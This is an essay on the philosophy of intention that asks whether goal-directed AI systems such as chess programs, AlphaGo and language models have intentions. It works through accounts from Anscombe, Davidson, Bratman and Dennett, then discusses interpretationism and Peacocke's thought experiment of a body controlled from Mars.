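# Can an AI system that pursues goals have intentions? The thought experiments and the evidence

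## What an intention is, and two kinds of account of it

An intention is the state of having settled on doing something or bringing something about, and it guides what one then does. People attribute intentions to each other in courtrooms, moral arguments and gossip, and they now attribute them to machines as well. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue a goal so reliably that the easiest way to predict their behaviour is to ask what they are trying to do. Whether such a system has intentions, or merely behaves as if it had them, depends partly on how it works and partly on what an intention is, a question philosophers disagreed about long before anyone built these systems.

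AI researchers have used the concept of intention in designing programs since the 1980s, yet *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) still lists a formal definition as an open problem. It cites the computer scientists Yoav Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, who called the attempt to give one "the road to hell". Part of the difficulty is that the word has several uses. A writer may intend to finish an article by the end of the month, type with the further intention of producing an opening sentence, and type intentionally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the main task for a theory is to explain what unites these uses, and theories differ over which use they treat as basic.

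### Desires, goals and aboutness

Suppose a commuter, Anna, intends to catch the 8:15 train. She also wants to catch it, but wanting is weaker than intending. She can rationally want both to catch the train and to stay in bed until nine, even though she knows she cannot do both, but she cannot rationally intend both. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, gives the example of a man who wants to play basketball today and finish a paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. He is irrational only if he intends both. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, makes the same distinction using someone who intends to catch the 3:10 bus. That person has committed to catching it and cannot rationally also intend to dawdle until 3:15.

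Intentions and desires do share a feature that beliefs lack, which is that the world is supposed to match them. Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, from which much of the modern debate descends, imagined a man with a shopping list and a detective who follows him, listing what he buys. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on the book, explains that if list and basket don't match, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the detective's list, and intentions and desires are like the shopper's. If Anna is still on the platform at 8:16, the fault is in what happened, not in her intention or desire.

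In engineering, a goal is just a target. For example, the driver of the 8:15 may hand the throttle to a speed controller whose goal is 100 miles an hour. The controller measures the speed, compares it with the target and adds power on an incline. Its behaviour is goal-directed, meaning that it changes with circumstances in ways that tend to bring about the same outcome. Anna's behaviour is goal-directed too, since she takes another road if her usual one is closed. But we need not suppose that the controller has settled on anything, or has given up another plan in order to hold its speed. The dispute is over what, if anything, a system needs besides a goal of this kind to have an intention.

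Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the property of being about something. Anna's belief that the train leaves at 8:15 has this property, and so does her fear that the train will be full, but neither is an intention. The adjective "intentional" can refer to either intentionality or intention, so Bridewell (2022) separates the two in a footnote in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*. The distinction matters for machines because showing that a state inside a program is about trains would not be enough to show that the program intends to do anything.

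### Anscombe and the question "Why?"

Anscombe starts with intentional action, which she defines as action to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies, the sense "in which the answer, if positive, gives a reason for acting". O'Brien quotes this definition in *Actions and questions* and calls the approach strikingly social. If someone asks Anna why she is running and she says that she wants to catch the 8:15, she has given a reason. Suppose that she knocked a cup off the table on her way out because a noise startled her. The noise explains why the cup fell, but it was not her reason for knocking it over. The question does not apply if she replies that she did not know she was doing it, or if the movement was involuntary. If she answers "No particular reason", the question still applies and the action is still intentional.

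If one keeps asking why someone is doing something, the answers fall into an order. Anscombe's example is a man who is moving his arm up and down to operate a pump. He is operating the pump to send water into a house, and he is sending the water, which is poisoned, to poison the people who live there. These are all descriptions of what he is doing, but his action is intentional only under the descriptions he grasps. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* explains, Anscombe thinks the man knows what he is doing without observing himself, just as a person writing on a board can know what she is writing without looking at it.

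Anscombe argues that no extra ingredient, present at the time of an action, makes it intentional. Thompson has since developed the idea that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it, however faintly. This idea has awkward results, several of which appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It implies that a man who intends to walk home by the shortest route, but has taken a wrong turn, is on his way to doing something that is no longer possible. It is also hard to explain how his steps are directed at the shortest route without mentioning an intention behind them. Another difficulty is that a person can intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which requires no preparatory steps.

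### Davidson's climber

Donald Davidson, an American philosopher, thought that reasons had to be causes. In a 1963 paper he argued that an action is both explained and caused by a desire for some end, together with a belief that the action will serve it. His argument relies on the fact that people can have more reasons for an action than they act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of Larry, who goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut. Larry would also like a bottle of cream soda, and believes he could get one at Gus's. Either desire would make sense of the trip, but suppose that only the desire for a haircut explains it. For Davidson, the difference is that this desire caused the trip. Some opponents reply that counterfactuals can account for the difference. Larry would still have gone if he hadn't wanted the soda, but would have stayed at home if he hadn't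 wanted the haircut, and on their view this can be true without a mental cause.

However, a movement can be caused by the right belief and desire without being intentional, as Davidson's own counterexample shows. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The want and the belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. They have caused exactly the movement they gave him reason to make, but he never chose to let go and did not do it intentionally. The belief and desire must therefore cause the action in the right way, and it is difficult to say what that way is without relying on the notion of intention.

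Alfred Mele proposed that the intention must be the proximate cause of the movement. Christopher Peacocke and others proposed that the movement must be sensitive to circumstances. A climber who meant to let go would have moved his hands differently on a stickier rope, whereas hands that slacken from nerves make no such adjustment. Harry Frankfurt required the agent to guide the movement while it happens, so no earlier cause would be enough. No repair has won general agreement. But they all make whether the movement was intentional depend on how it came about or what kept it on course, and a snapshot of the loosening hand wouldn't show either.

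Davidson also changed his mind about what an intention is. In 1963 he treated the phrase "the intention with which she did it" as a way of redescribing an action, not as the name of a separate state. This account does not cover someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book, because there is no action to redescribe. By 1978 he treated intending as a state in its own right, an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Most philosophers since have agreed that intention is a state of mind, but few have accepted that it is this judgement.

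### Bratman: commitment within a plan

Michael Bratman objected that judging an option desirable does not settle anything. A person who finds two holidays equally attractive still has to pick one. Picking one produces an intention. Bratman takes this to be a distinct state of mind, not a combination of desires and beliefs, that can be recognised by its role in a plan. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992) describes that role using Bratman's own flight home to San Francisco, but Anna's train illustrates it equally well.

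Once Anna intends to catch the 8:15, she has to work out how to get to the station. She need not know how when she forms the intention, since plans begin partial and people fill them in as the time approaches. The intention also rules out options incompatible with it, so a breakfast meeting that ends at half past eight is no longer something to weigh against the train. When the time comes, the intention will normally control what she does, or at least lead her to try.

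An intention also resists reconsideration. If Anna hears at ten to eight about an emptier train at 8:40, she will normally stick to her plan to catch the 8:15. Bratman argues that this can be reasonable even if she would have switched trains had she stopped to think, because stopping to think takes time and may upset arrangements that she and others have built around the first plan. But if she learns that the operator has cancelled the 8:15, she must think again, since she cannot rationally intend what she believes she cannot do. Bratman thinks people have intentions because they have limited time to deliberate and a pressing need to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. AI researchers found this list of roles attractive and soon wrote formal versions of it.

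The theory implies that a person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. Bratman's example is a man playing two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and he knows that the machines are linked so that he cannot hit both. He tries for both anyway, sensibly, because this improves his chance of hitting one. Through skill he hits target 1, and so hits it intentionally. If he also intended to hit it, then by symmetry he intended to hit target 2, and he had two intentions that he knew he could not jointly fulfil. That would be irrational, and he has done nothing irrational. So he must have intended something less, such as trying for each. Hugh McCann has objected that this multiplies states that are almost intentions. One alternative is to say that the man did intend to hit both targets and that the rule against incompatible intentions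 has exceptions.

### The two bombers

What a person intends also differs from what they merely foresee. The standard illustration comes from Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school and kill the children there in order to terrorise the population and weaken the enemy. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant, knowing that this will kill the children in the school next to it. He has worried about their deaths and concluded that the gain outweighs them. Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber expects them as a side effect. Even so, Bratman does not deny that Strategic Bomber kills the children intentionally.

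Bratman's list of roles helps explain the difference. Because Terror Bomber aims to kill the children, he has to work out how, which includes finding out when they will be in class. He also has to rule out any other operation that would lead the enemy to evacuate the school first. Strategic Bomber doesn't have to work out how to kill the children. If the school were empty that morning, he would be relieved and would still bomb the plant.

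In a related case from Anscombe, the man at the pump knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. She holds that this answer is not among those that define intentional action, though she also asks whether a man can determine his intentions just by saying what they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposite view, that such a man poisons the household intentionally without intending to.

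Di Nucci thinks the bomber example is less clear than it looks. If both pilots want to weaken the enemy and both believe that either method would work, their desires and beliefs cannot explain the difference in their intentions. Di Nucci's main target is the moral use of the example, and he argues that people may object to Terror Bomber simply because he chose the worse of two equally effective plans. But the psychological puzzle has an answer that Bratman would welcome, which is that an intention is a further state in addition to what the pilots want and believe.

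### Inner state or pattern in behaviour

Suppose both pilots drop the same bombs on the same spot, so that nobody on the ground could tell the raids apart. What makes it true that the pilots have different intentions?

On one kind of account, the pilots differ because Terror Bomber is in an inner state that Strategic Bomber is not in. An intention is an inner state of a subject, meaning whoever or whatever has the state, as opposed to the mechanism that produces the movements. Bratman's theory is of this kind, and Davidson's causal account appears to need a similar state as the cause.

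On the rival kind of account, an intention is just a pattern in a longer stretch of behaviour, including what the agent would have done if things had been different. Terror Bomber, for example, would have looked for another school to bomb if this one had closed. On this view, anything that shows the pattern has the intention, whatever goes on inside it. Anscombe is hard to place because she refuses to look for an inner ingredient but requires agents to know what they are doing and be able to say why, which is much more than suitably organised movement.

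Behaviourism is the pattern view in its purest form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) distinguishes two versions. Logical behaviourists held that statements about mental states are equivalent in meaning to statements about dispositions to behave, so "Amelia is thirsty" means something like "Amelia will drink water if someone offers it". Scientific behaviourists, led by the psychologists John Watson and B. F. Skinner, tried to explain human and animal behaviour as regular responses to stimuli, without mentioning inner states. Both ran into the problem that no mental state leads to any particular behaviour except in combination with others. Gene believes that it will rain but leaves his umbrella at home because he likes singing in the rain. Anna's intention to catch the 8:15 will make her run only if she believes that she is late. A good actor can also produce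 all the behaviour of pain without feeling any.

Functionalism brings the other mental states back into the definition. It defines a mental state by its causal role, that is, its relations to inputs, behaviour and other mental states. Hilary Putnam's early version modelled the mind on a computer with a table of instructions. Each instruction has the form "if the machine is in state *S<sub>i</sub>* and receives input *I<sub>j</sub>*, it goes into state *S<sub>k</sub>* and produces output *O<sub>l</sub>*". The same input can thus lead to different behaviour, depending on the machine's current state. The definition doesn't specify what the states are made of, so neurons or silicon would do equally well.

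Functionalism falls between the two kinds of account. Like the inner-state view, it requires the right internal organisation, so two systems could behave alike but have different mental states. But it requires only that the states play the right roles, and no subject beyond the system that has them. Bratman's list is easily turned into a functionalist definition, on which an intention is any state that sets problems about means, excludes incompatible options and resists reconsideration. Someone who thinks that intentions belong to a subject in some richer sense will find this definition too broad, while a strict behaviourist will object that it requires any particular internal organisation.

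### Why reliable prediction does not decide

If we can reliably predict what a system will do by attributing goals to it, that may seem enough to show that it has intentions.

Predictability alone is not enough for intention. Astronomers can say where Jupiter will be on a given night fifty years from now, with far more confidence than anyone can say whether Anna will catch her train, and nobody concludes that Jupiter intends to be there. Defenders of the pattern view have a good reply. They argue that Jupiter's motion is not goal-directed, because if something knocked it off course, it would settle into a new orbit and do nothing to return to the old one. Adding that Jupiter wants to be in Taurus also doesn't help an astronomer, who can already predict its path from its mass, position and velocity. The predictions that matter, they say, are successful ones made by treating a thing as a rational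 agent with beliefs and desires, which Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance.

That rules out the planets, but the two kinds of account still disagree about other cases. Bridewell considers AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Lee could not have predicted its moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do to win. Yet Bridewell holds that nothing in the program's structure corresponds to an intention, a belief or a desire. If he is right, then on an inner-state account AlphaGo did not intend to win, while on a pattern account it may well have. Supporters of both accounts can accept every correct prediction that Lee made, so more predictions of the same kind would not change either side's view. A better test would compare cases in which the same behaviour is produced in different ways.

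## The thermostat and the chess computer: prediction as the test

The best-known defence of the pattern view began with *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), which described three methods, called stances, that an opponent could use to predict a chess computer's next move. Suppose Anna has caught her train and is playing chess against a computer. She has left a knight undefended, but if the computer takes it, it will lose a rook a few moves later. Anna wants to predict whether the computer will take the knight.

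### One move predicted in three ways

Using the physical stance, Anna would work out the computer's reply from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. She would trace the energy of her keystroke through every circuit to the resulting move. Dennett thinks this would work in principle but calls it "a pointless and herculean labor". People mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

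From the design stance, she would ignore what the machine is made of and assume that each part does its job. With a copy of the program, she could follow its instructions by hand, score each legal move as the program does, and predict that the machine will play the one with the highest score. She would be right unless the machine malfunctioned. People predict when an alarm clock will ring in the same way, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery.

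From the intentional stance, she ignores the circuits and the program and assumes that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and the position, and will choose the best move available. Taking the knight would lose a rook, so she predicts that the computer will leave the knight alone. This prediction is riskier because it can fail if the program is badly designed, as well as if the computer malfunctions. For example, a program that looks only one move ahead would take the knight. But Dennett observed that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. Anyone who hoped to beat one had to treat it rather like a human opponent.

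### The procedure

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) sets out the intentional stance step by step. One decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. One then predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do.

Applying the word "ought" requires some rules. For beliefs, the rule is to attribute to the thing every truth relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. If Anna has just looked at the departure board, we can assume that she knows her platform, but not that she knows how many people in the station wear glasses. False beliefs need a special explanation, which usually starts from true ones. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the next barstool still has true beliefs that he is in a bar and that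 he seems to see a snake.

We first attribute desires for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then desires for whatever the system believes is a means to these. If it can speak, we can attribute far more specific desires, such as the desire for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of white Burgundy. We also start by assuming that the system is perfectly rational, and lower that estimate as we find mistakes.

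Using the stance often gives a short list of likely actions instead of a single prediction. A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. Similarly, we can't use the stance to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but we may be able to predict with confidence which side the politician will take.

### Why the thermostat counts

Dennett applies the procedure to clams, apple trees and some very simple machines. He says a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room is warm enough. Bennett spells out such an explanation in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, where the thermostat closed the switch at noon because it perceived that the temperature was below 65 degrees, wanted it to be 65, and thought that closing the switch would raise it.

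Dennett declines to separate real believers from things we merely find it handy to treat as believers, even though the natural response is that the thermostat only behaves as if it believed and wanted these things. He thinks the sorting would be endless or would end in an arbitrary ruling. He starts instead from the fact that the stance works on some things, at least a little, and fails on others.

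The prediction test is useful only if some objects fail it. Dennett imagines attributing to a lectern the belief that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and an overriding desire to stay there. The lectern stays put, as a rational agent with that belief and desire would. But we already knew it would stay put and chose the belief and desire to fit, so attributing them adds no predictive power.

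An engineer could make the same complaint about the thermostat. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, partly conceded this. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) report in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that he thought attributing beliefs to a thermostat was straightforward but not very useful, and that such talk was most useful for machines whose inner workings are opaque. Bennett's condition is stricter. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Describing these episodes as attempts to get food reveals what they have in common, which a physiological description is unlikely to do. The thermostat seems to fail this condition, since a description of one simple mechanism already covers everything it does.

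Dennett accepts that the thermostat is a very poor example of a believer, and he explains how it differs from a person. Even on a generous count, it has only about half a dozen beliefs, and it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With a different sensor and switch, the same mechanism would regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state is about a particular boiler only because someone attached it to that boiler.

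Suppose that engineers give the thermostat an eye that can spot people shivering and an ear so that people can tell it they are cold. They teach it enough geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and let it buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition connects its internal states to more of the world and makes the device harder to use for anything except heating rooms. A person is much further along the same scale, with so many connections to the world that almost any change in the world would affect the person's internal states. Dennett finds no "magic moment" along this scale, but he thinks the difference in degree is so great that understanding a thermostat is very little help in understanding how a person works.

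### The objection from convenience

If whether something has beliefs and intentions depends on how well a predictive strategy works, it seems to depend on who is predicting. Dennett's 1971 article is open to this objection because it says that the decision to adopt the intentional stance is pragmatic, and that calling something an intentional system does not imply that it really has beliefs and desires. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, finds hints in the article that such attributions are convenient but strictly speaking mistaken. A novice may need the stance to make sense of a thermostat, while an engineer does not. If need were the test, the thermostat would have beliefs only for the novice. A physicist who knew enough about human bodies would not need the stance even for people.

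By 1981 Dennett agreed that this would be intolerable. He answered that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact.

He illustrates this with imaginary Martians, adapted from an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. They are such good physicists that they can follow Wall Street as a swarm of particles and predict the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance, without thinking of anyone as a trader. These Martians only observe, unlike the computer on Mars in Christopher Peacocke's example, which operates a human-looking body by radio.

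The Martians watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords will vibrate. Dennett says they have still missed something if they don't see that this broker, or a different one, could have placed the order with countless other movements and had much the same effect on the market. All these movements belong together because each is a way of ordering the shares. Similarly, someone who doesn't realise that many different devices could serve as a spark plug has failed to understand the engine.

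In a second scene, a Martian and a human compete at prediction. They watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone, ask whether the caller is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and tell him to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive carrying two people and a bottle of wine. The Martian predicts this too, but he has to calculate every turn and near collision on the way, so the human's success looks like magic to him.

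One possible reply is that the Martians are such good physicists that they could also calculate what the market would have done if the broker had dialled with his other hand, and after enough such calculations they would find the pattern. Dennett can welcome this reply, since he only needs the pattern to be there for anyone who looks. But the thought experiment does not settle whether such a pattern is all there is to having an intention or just good evidence of one.

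### What makes a pattern real

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness to define a pattern precisely. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. For example, sending a picture of 900 black or white dots one dot at a time takes 900 bits, whatever the picture shows. If the dots form regular bars, a shorter message can give the rule (ten rows of ninety dots, alternating ten black and ten white) and list the few dots that break it. As a printer adds more random dots, the list of exceptions grows until the message is no shorter than the dot-by-dot list, and the pattern is gone.

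The chess computer appears again in the Game of Life, a world with very simple physics devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell stays as it is if two of its eight neighbours are on, turns on or stays on if three are, and is otherwise off. Anyone who can see the whole grid can predict its future perfectly by applying this rule. A vast arrangement of cells could work as a computer and play chess. Someone who realised this could predict its future by working out White's best move, instead of tracking a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand ticks. The stance would save this work even for someone who knew the physics completely, so it isn't just a way of coping with ignorance.

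A system does not pass the test just because people feel an urge to see purpose in it. In *Contextual emergence of intentionality*, beim Graben (2018) describes an experiment in which physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres assembled into snakes, some of which swam about, picked up loose spheres and sped up as they grew. Viewers found it hard not to see a hungry predator. But a snake's path was erratic, and attributing hunger to it predicts little except that it will pick up more spheres. Beim Graben concludes that the stance gives only a necessary condition for really having beliefs. Dennett thinks the condition is also sufficient, as long as the attribution predicts reliably and in enough detail.

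Dennett describes two gamblers who bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple rule and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated rule and makes few. Both get rich, so both patterns are real, and there may be no reason to say that only one of them is right. Likewise, two accounts of what a person intends might predict her equally well while making different mistakes. Dennett accepts that, on his definition, there is then no further fact about which account is correct. Anyone who thinks of an intention as an inner state will object that the person must have settled on one thing or the other, even if nobody can tell which.

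### Interpretationism stated

Interpretationism, as Lederman and Mahowald formulate it, is the general view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well. A hypothesis does this if it is sufficiently simpler than its rivals and predicts accurately enough across a wide enough range of circumstances, including ones that never arise. Gravitation explains an apple's fall better than a desire to reach the ground does, because it is at least as simple and better predicts what the apple would do in other conditions. But when a man buys coffee, an explanation in terms of his cells would be vastly more complex than one that mentions his desire for coffee, and would not be accurate enough to make up for it.

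A closely related definition comes from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote. He defines belief and desire together:

- To desire *P* is to be disposed to do what would tend to bring *P* about if all one's beliefs were true.
- To believe *P* is to be disposed to do what would tend to satisfy one's desires if *P* and all one's other beliefs were true.

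Suppose Anna runs to platform 4. She may want to catch the 8:15 and believe it leaves from there, or she may want to avoid it and believe it leaves from platform 9. We can tell which only from her behaviour in other situations. Stalnaker's definition matches all of a system's beliefs and desires, taken together, with all its dispositions to act, whereas the behaviourists gave each mental state its own behaviour. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini class his definition as dispositionalism, which differs from interpretationism mainly in not mentioning an interpreter.

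Stalnaker's definition leaves out intention, but an interpretationist can add it. On this view, Anna has settled on the 8:15 if we predict her behavior better by supposing that she has than by relying on her beliefs and desires alone. The commitment Bratman describes would show up as an extra regularity in her behavior.

### List's case for artificial agents

The philosopher Christian List uses the stance to argue that many existing AI systems are agents. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he defines an intentional agent as something that can act toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs, which represent how things are, and desires, which represent a target or a ranking of outcomes. He argues that if we described many AI systems only by their algorithms, we would leave out abilities such as adapting to change and pursuing goals, and that this gives us good reason to view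 them as agents.

One doubt is that a language model may answer the same question differently for different users, which suggests that no stable belief underlies its answers. List replies, following Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, that a system trained only to predict text might still develop states that work as beliefs, because representing the world accurately helps with prediction. Whether a particular system has such states is largely an empirical matter. As evidence that some do, he cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that reliably encode places and times.

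List also rejects the objection that agency is a useful fiction and these systems are just mechanisms, arguing that a thing can have true descriptions at several levels. A voter is a biophysical system in which neurons fire, but explaining the vote still requires saying what the voter wanted. A computer is electricity flowing through chips, but software engineers also need to describe the programs it runs. List adds that a description's usefulness is evidence that it is true. Physicists believe in gravity and electromagnetism because assuming them explains how things behave. Likewise, if treating a system as an agent explains its behaviour well, and especially if nothing else does, that is evidence that it is one.

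The point about levels answers the objection that a machine cannot have intentions because it is a mechanism. But it gives no positive reason to think that a machine has them, since someone can accept that the software is real and still deny that it intends anything. The positive case therefore depends on usefulness as evidence, and here List differs from Dennett. For List, the success of the stance indicates agency in the way that a driving licence indicates that its holder can drive, although the ability does not consist in having the licence. For a stronger interpretationist, an interpreter "renders them a believer in the first place", as Curry (2021) puts it in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*.

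List also sees no need to treat a thermostat or a chess computer as an agent that makes choices. He thinks we can explain the chess computer's behaviour equally well by describing it as a fixed rule that takes each board position to the next. That is hard to reconcile with the opponent's situation in 1971, when nobody could have written out such a rule for a strong program, or used it without running the program itself. List allows that we may treat a system as an agent when it is too complex for any other explanation to be practical, and a good chess computer seems to meet that standard.

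### What an interpretationist has to accept

According to interpretationism, a system's intentions depend only on what it does and what it would do. Lederman and Mahowald call this a stark picture, on which people's beliefs and intentions do not come from their inner workings or conscious experience. If two systems would behave identically in every possible situation, any attribution of intentions that explains one will explain the other equally well, so an interpretationist has to say that they have the same intentions. Behaving alike on one occasion, as the two bombers may, does not guarantee the same intentions.

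What a state is about can depend on a system's surroundings, as with the thermostat and its boiler, so the two systems must also be in the same surroundings. Byrne defines the view in terms of an ideal interpreter, whose judgements about what someone believes always match the facts, and points out that we could also tell this interpreter about the inside of the system. In this weaker form of the view, the interpreter can take into account any inner discovery that would show the system has no beliefs. But a defender of this version has to say which inner facts matter and why, and Dennett and Davidson both hold that the interpreter need not look inside.

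Dennett expects anything that behaves like a person to have a rich internal organisation, because a cruder system could not cope with so many situations. This is a claim about what could be built in practice, and it is not part of his definition of a believer. In Peacocke's example, radio control from Mars produces all of a person's behaviour, and in one by the philosopher Ned Block, a stored list of responses does. By Dennett's definition, both systems would have all of a person's intentions.

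## Peacocke's Body: human behaviour controlled from Mars

Christopher Peacocke introduced the Body in *Sense and Content* (1983) as a counterexample to the idea that behaving the right way is enough to have a mind. The Body is an ordinary human body with working eyes, ears and muscles but no brain. A computer on Mars is linked by radio to the nerves that would normally lead to a brain. It receives signals from the senses and sends signals to the muscles. Cameron (2013) retells the story in *Aliens, Dreams and Strange Machines* and defends the opposite view, that the Body does have a mind.

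Highly intelligent Martians designed the computer, but they do not steer the Body. They made sure the computer has a record of the Body's history and gave it a "vast but finite number of conditionals" (Peacocke's phrase, quoted by Byrne). Each conditional specifies how a typical human with a certain past would respond to certain stimulation. The number is finite because human senses can distinguish only a limited number of situations and human lives are limited in length.

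Because the conditionals cover every combination of past and present, the computer can make the Body behave exactly as a human being would in any circumstances, including ones that never arise. If the computer could not handle an earthquake or an odd question, interpretationists could say that the Body lacks intentions because it would not always behave as a human being would.

Peacocke thinks we have a strong intuition that the Body has no propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing that it will rain or intending to stay dry. He says the same of the Body together with the computer and the radio links, which he calls "just a Martian marionette".

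Later writers have altered the story. The word "marionette" suggests that someone is pulling strings, and Byrne writes of "Martian puppeteers, with their evil intentions", though only to argue that the example can do without them. In Peacocke's version, the Martians did their work in advance. Cameron doubts that, in many situations, there is any one thing a typical human would do, so she has the Martians invent a particular character with its own personality. Her change does not harm the example, but a live puppeteer would, because the Body's movements might express the puppeteer's intentions.

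### Taking an umbrella

Suppose Anna is about to leave home when she sees the sky darken and comes to believe that it will rain. She wants to stay dry, remembers that her umbrella is in the stand by the door, and decides to take it. If the stand is empty, she looks in the cupboard, because she still intends to take the umbrella. Her belief about the rain also makes her close the bedroom window and, when a neighbour asks about the umbrella, answer that it looks like rain.

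Suppose the Body is in the same hall under the same sky. Light reaches its eyes, and the radio link sends the signals from its optic nerves to the computer on Mars. The computer adds them to its record, finds the conditional that fits the record, and sends back the muscle signals that the conditional specifies. The Body reaches for the stand. If the stand is empty, the new signals lengthen the record, a different conditional fits, and the Body walks to the cupboard. Other conditionals make it close the window and tell the neighbour that it looks like rain.

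An onlooker would see no difference, but the causes are very different. A single belief causes what Anna does with her umbrella and her window and what she tells her neighbour. If a weather forecast convinced her that the day would stay dry, all three would change. The computer has a separate conditional for each, so a Martian technician could erase the one for the window and leave the one for the neighbour's question. The Body's movements fit together only because the Martians worked out what a human being would do in each case and wrote it down.

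The computer also contains nothing that corresponds to having settled on the umbrella and that persists while the Body walks from the stand to the cupboard. The record of the Body's history does persist, and it affects everything the Body does, so it is the nearest thing in the system to a memory. But it only lists what has happened, with no separate item for expecting rain or wanting to stay dry that could combine with other items to produce a new movement.

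### The argument in steps

Peacocke explains his verdict by appeal to folk psychology, our everyday understanding of how mental states lead to one another and to action. According to folk psychology, experiences give rise to beliefs, memories preserve them, and beliefs and desires together lead to intentions. Peacocke claims that no states of the Body and its computer stand in these relations. We can reconstruct his argument as follows:

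1. In any circumstances, the Body behaves exactly as a human being would.
2. If the right behaviour, actual and possible, is enough for having intentions, then the Body has intentions, either alone or together with the computer.
3. A system has intentions only if it has inner states that stand in the relations folk psychology describes.
4. Neither the Body alone nor the Body with the computer has such states.
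5. So the Body has no intentions, either alone or with the computer.
6. So the right behaviour is not enough for having intentions.

Step 3 is already close to an inner-state account of intention, and a committed interpretationist has no reason to grant it. Peacocke therefore needs the intuition that the Body is a mere marionette. The intuition supports step 5 directly, and steps 3 and 4 then explain why it is correct. Anyone who lacks the intuition can accept the first two steps and conclude that the Body does have intentions. Cameron lacks it, and she thinks Dennett does too.

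For step 3, Peacocke requires the causes of behaviour to be organised so that a belief can combine with a desire to produce an intention, which can then guide what the body does. This does not require neurons, or anything at all inside the Body. In Dennett's 1978 story "Where Am I?", Dennett's brain controls his body through radio transmitters, and Peacocke agrees that this brain can think. The story also features a computer that duplicates the brain's information processing and speed, and Cameron presumes that Peacocke would count this computer as a thinker too. A functionalist could agree with all of this.

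Step 4 depends on how the computer stores its conditionals. If it stores a plain list, with one entry for each possible history, the umbrella example makes the step plausible. But the computer could instead store the conditionals in compressed form, as rules it uses to work out each response when needed. Cameron compares the Body to a machine of this second sort, which Ned Block described in 1981. That machine controls a robot by using a description of a particular woman's body, neurobiology or psychology to work out how she would behave.

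Block objects that it is "hardly obvious" that such a machine is thinking when it manipulates descriptions of someone's thinking. This objection is much weaker than Peacocke's. To work out from the woman's psychology what she would do under a dark sky, the machine must represent her as believing that it will rain and as wanting to stay dry, and combine the two. Its states then stand in something like the relations that folk psychology describes, even if we can still ask whether they are beliefs or only descriptions of beliefs. Peacocke's argument is therefore strongest if the computer on Mars holds a plain list, and from here on we can assume that it does.

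### Where the control is, and how it works

The Body's control centre is unusual in two ways. It is on Mars, and it works by matching a record against a list. Readers can easily mistake a reaction to the distance for a reaction to the list.

Byrne separates the computer's location from the way the Body works by imagining the computer shrunk to the size of a human brain and put inside the Body. He thinks that, on reflection, we should judge the Body's mind just as we did before the move. The move would also remove the signal delay. A radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a Body controlled from Mars could never catch a falling cup. With the computer in its skull, the Body no longer resembles a puppet, so if we still think it has no intentions, our reason must be the way it works.

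We can also change the distance between a body and its controller without changing how the system works. In *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson imagine an android whose computer imitates the operation of a human brain neuron by neuron. They then move the computer outside the android, connect the two by radio, and remark that this can hardly matter from a functionalist's perspective. A long connection can play the same causal role as a short one if the signals arrive in time. It would be strange if Anna lost all her beliefs when a surgeon replaced her optic nerves, which are a few centimetres long, with longer connections that worked equally well.

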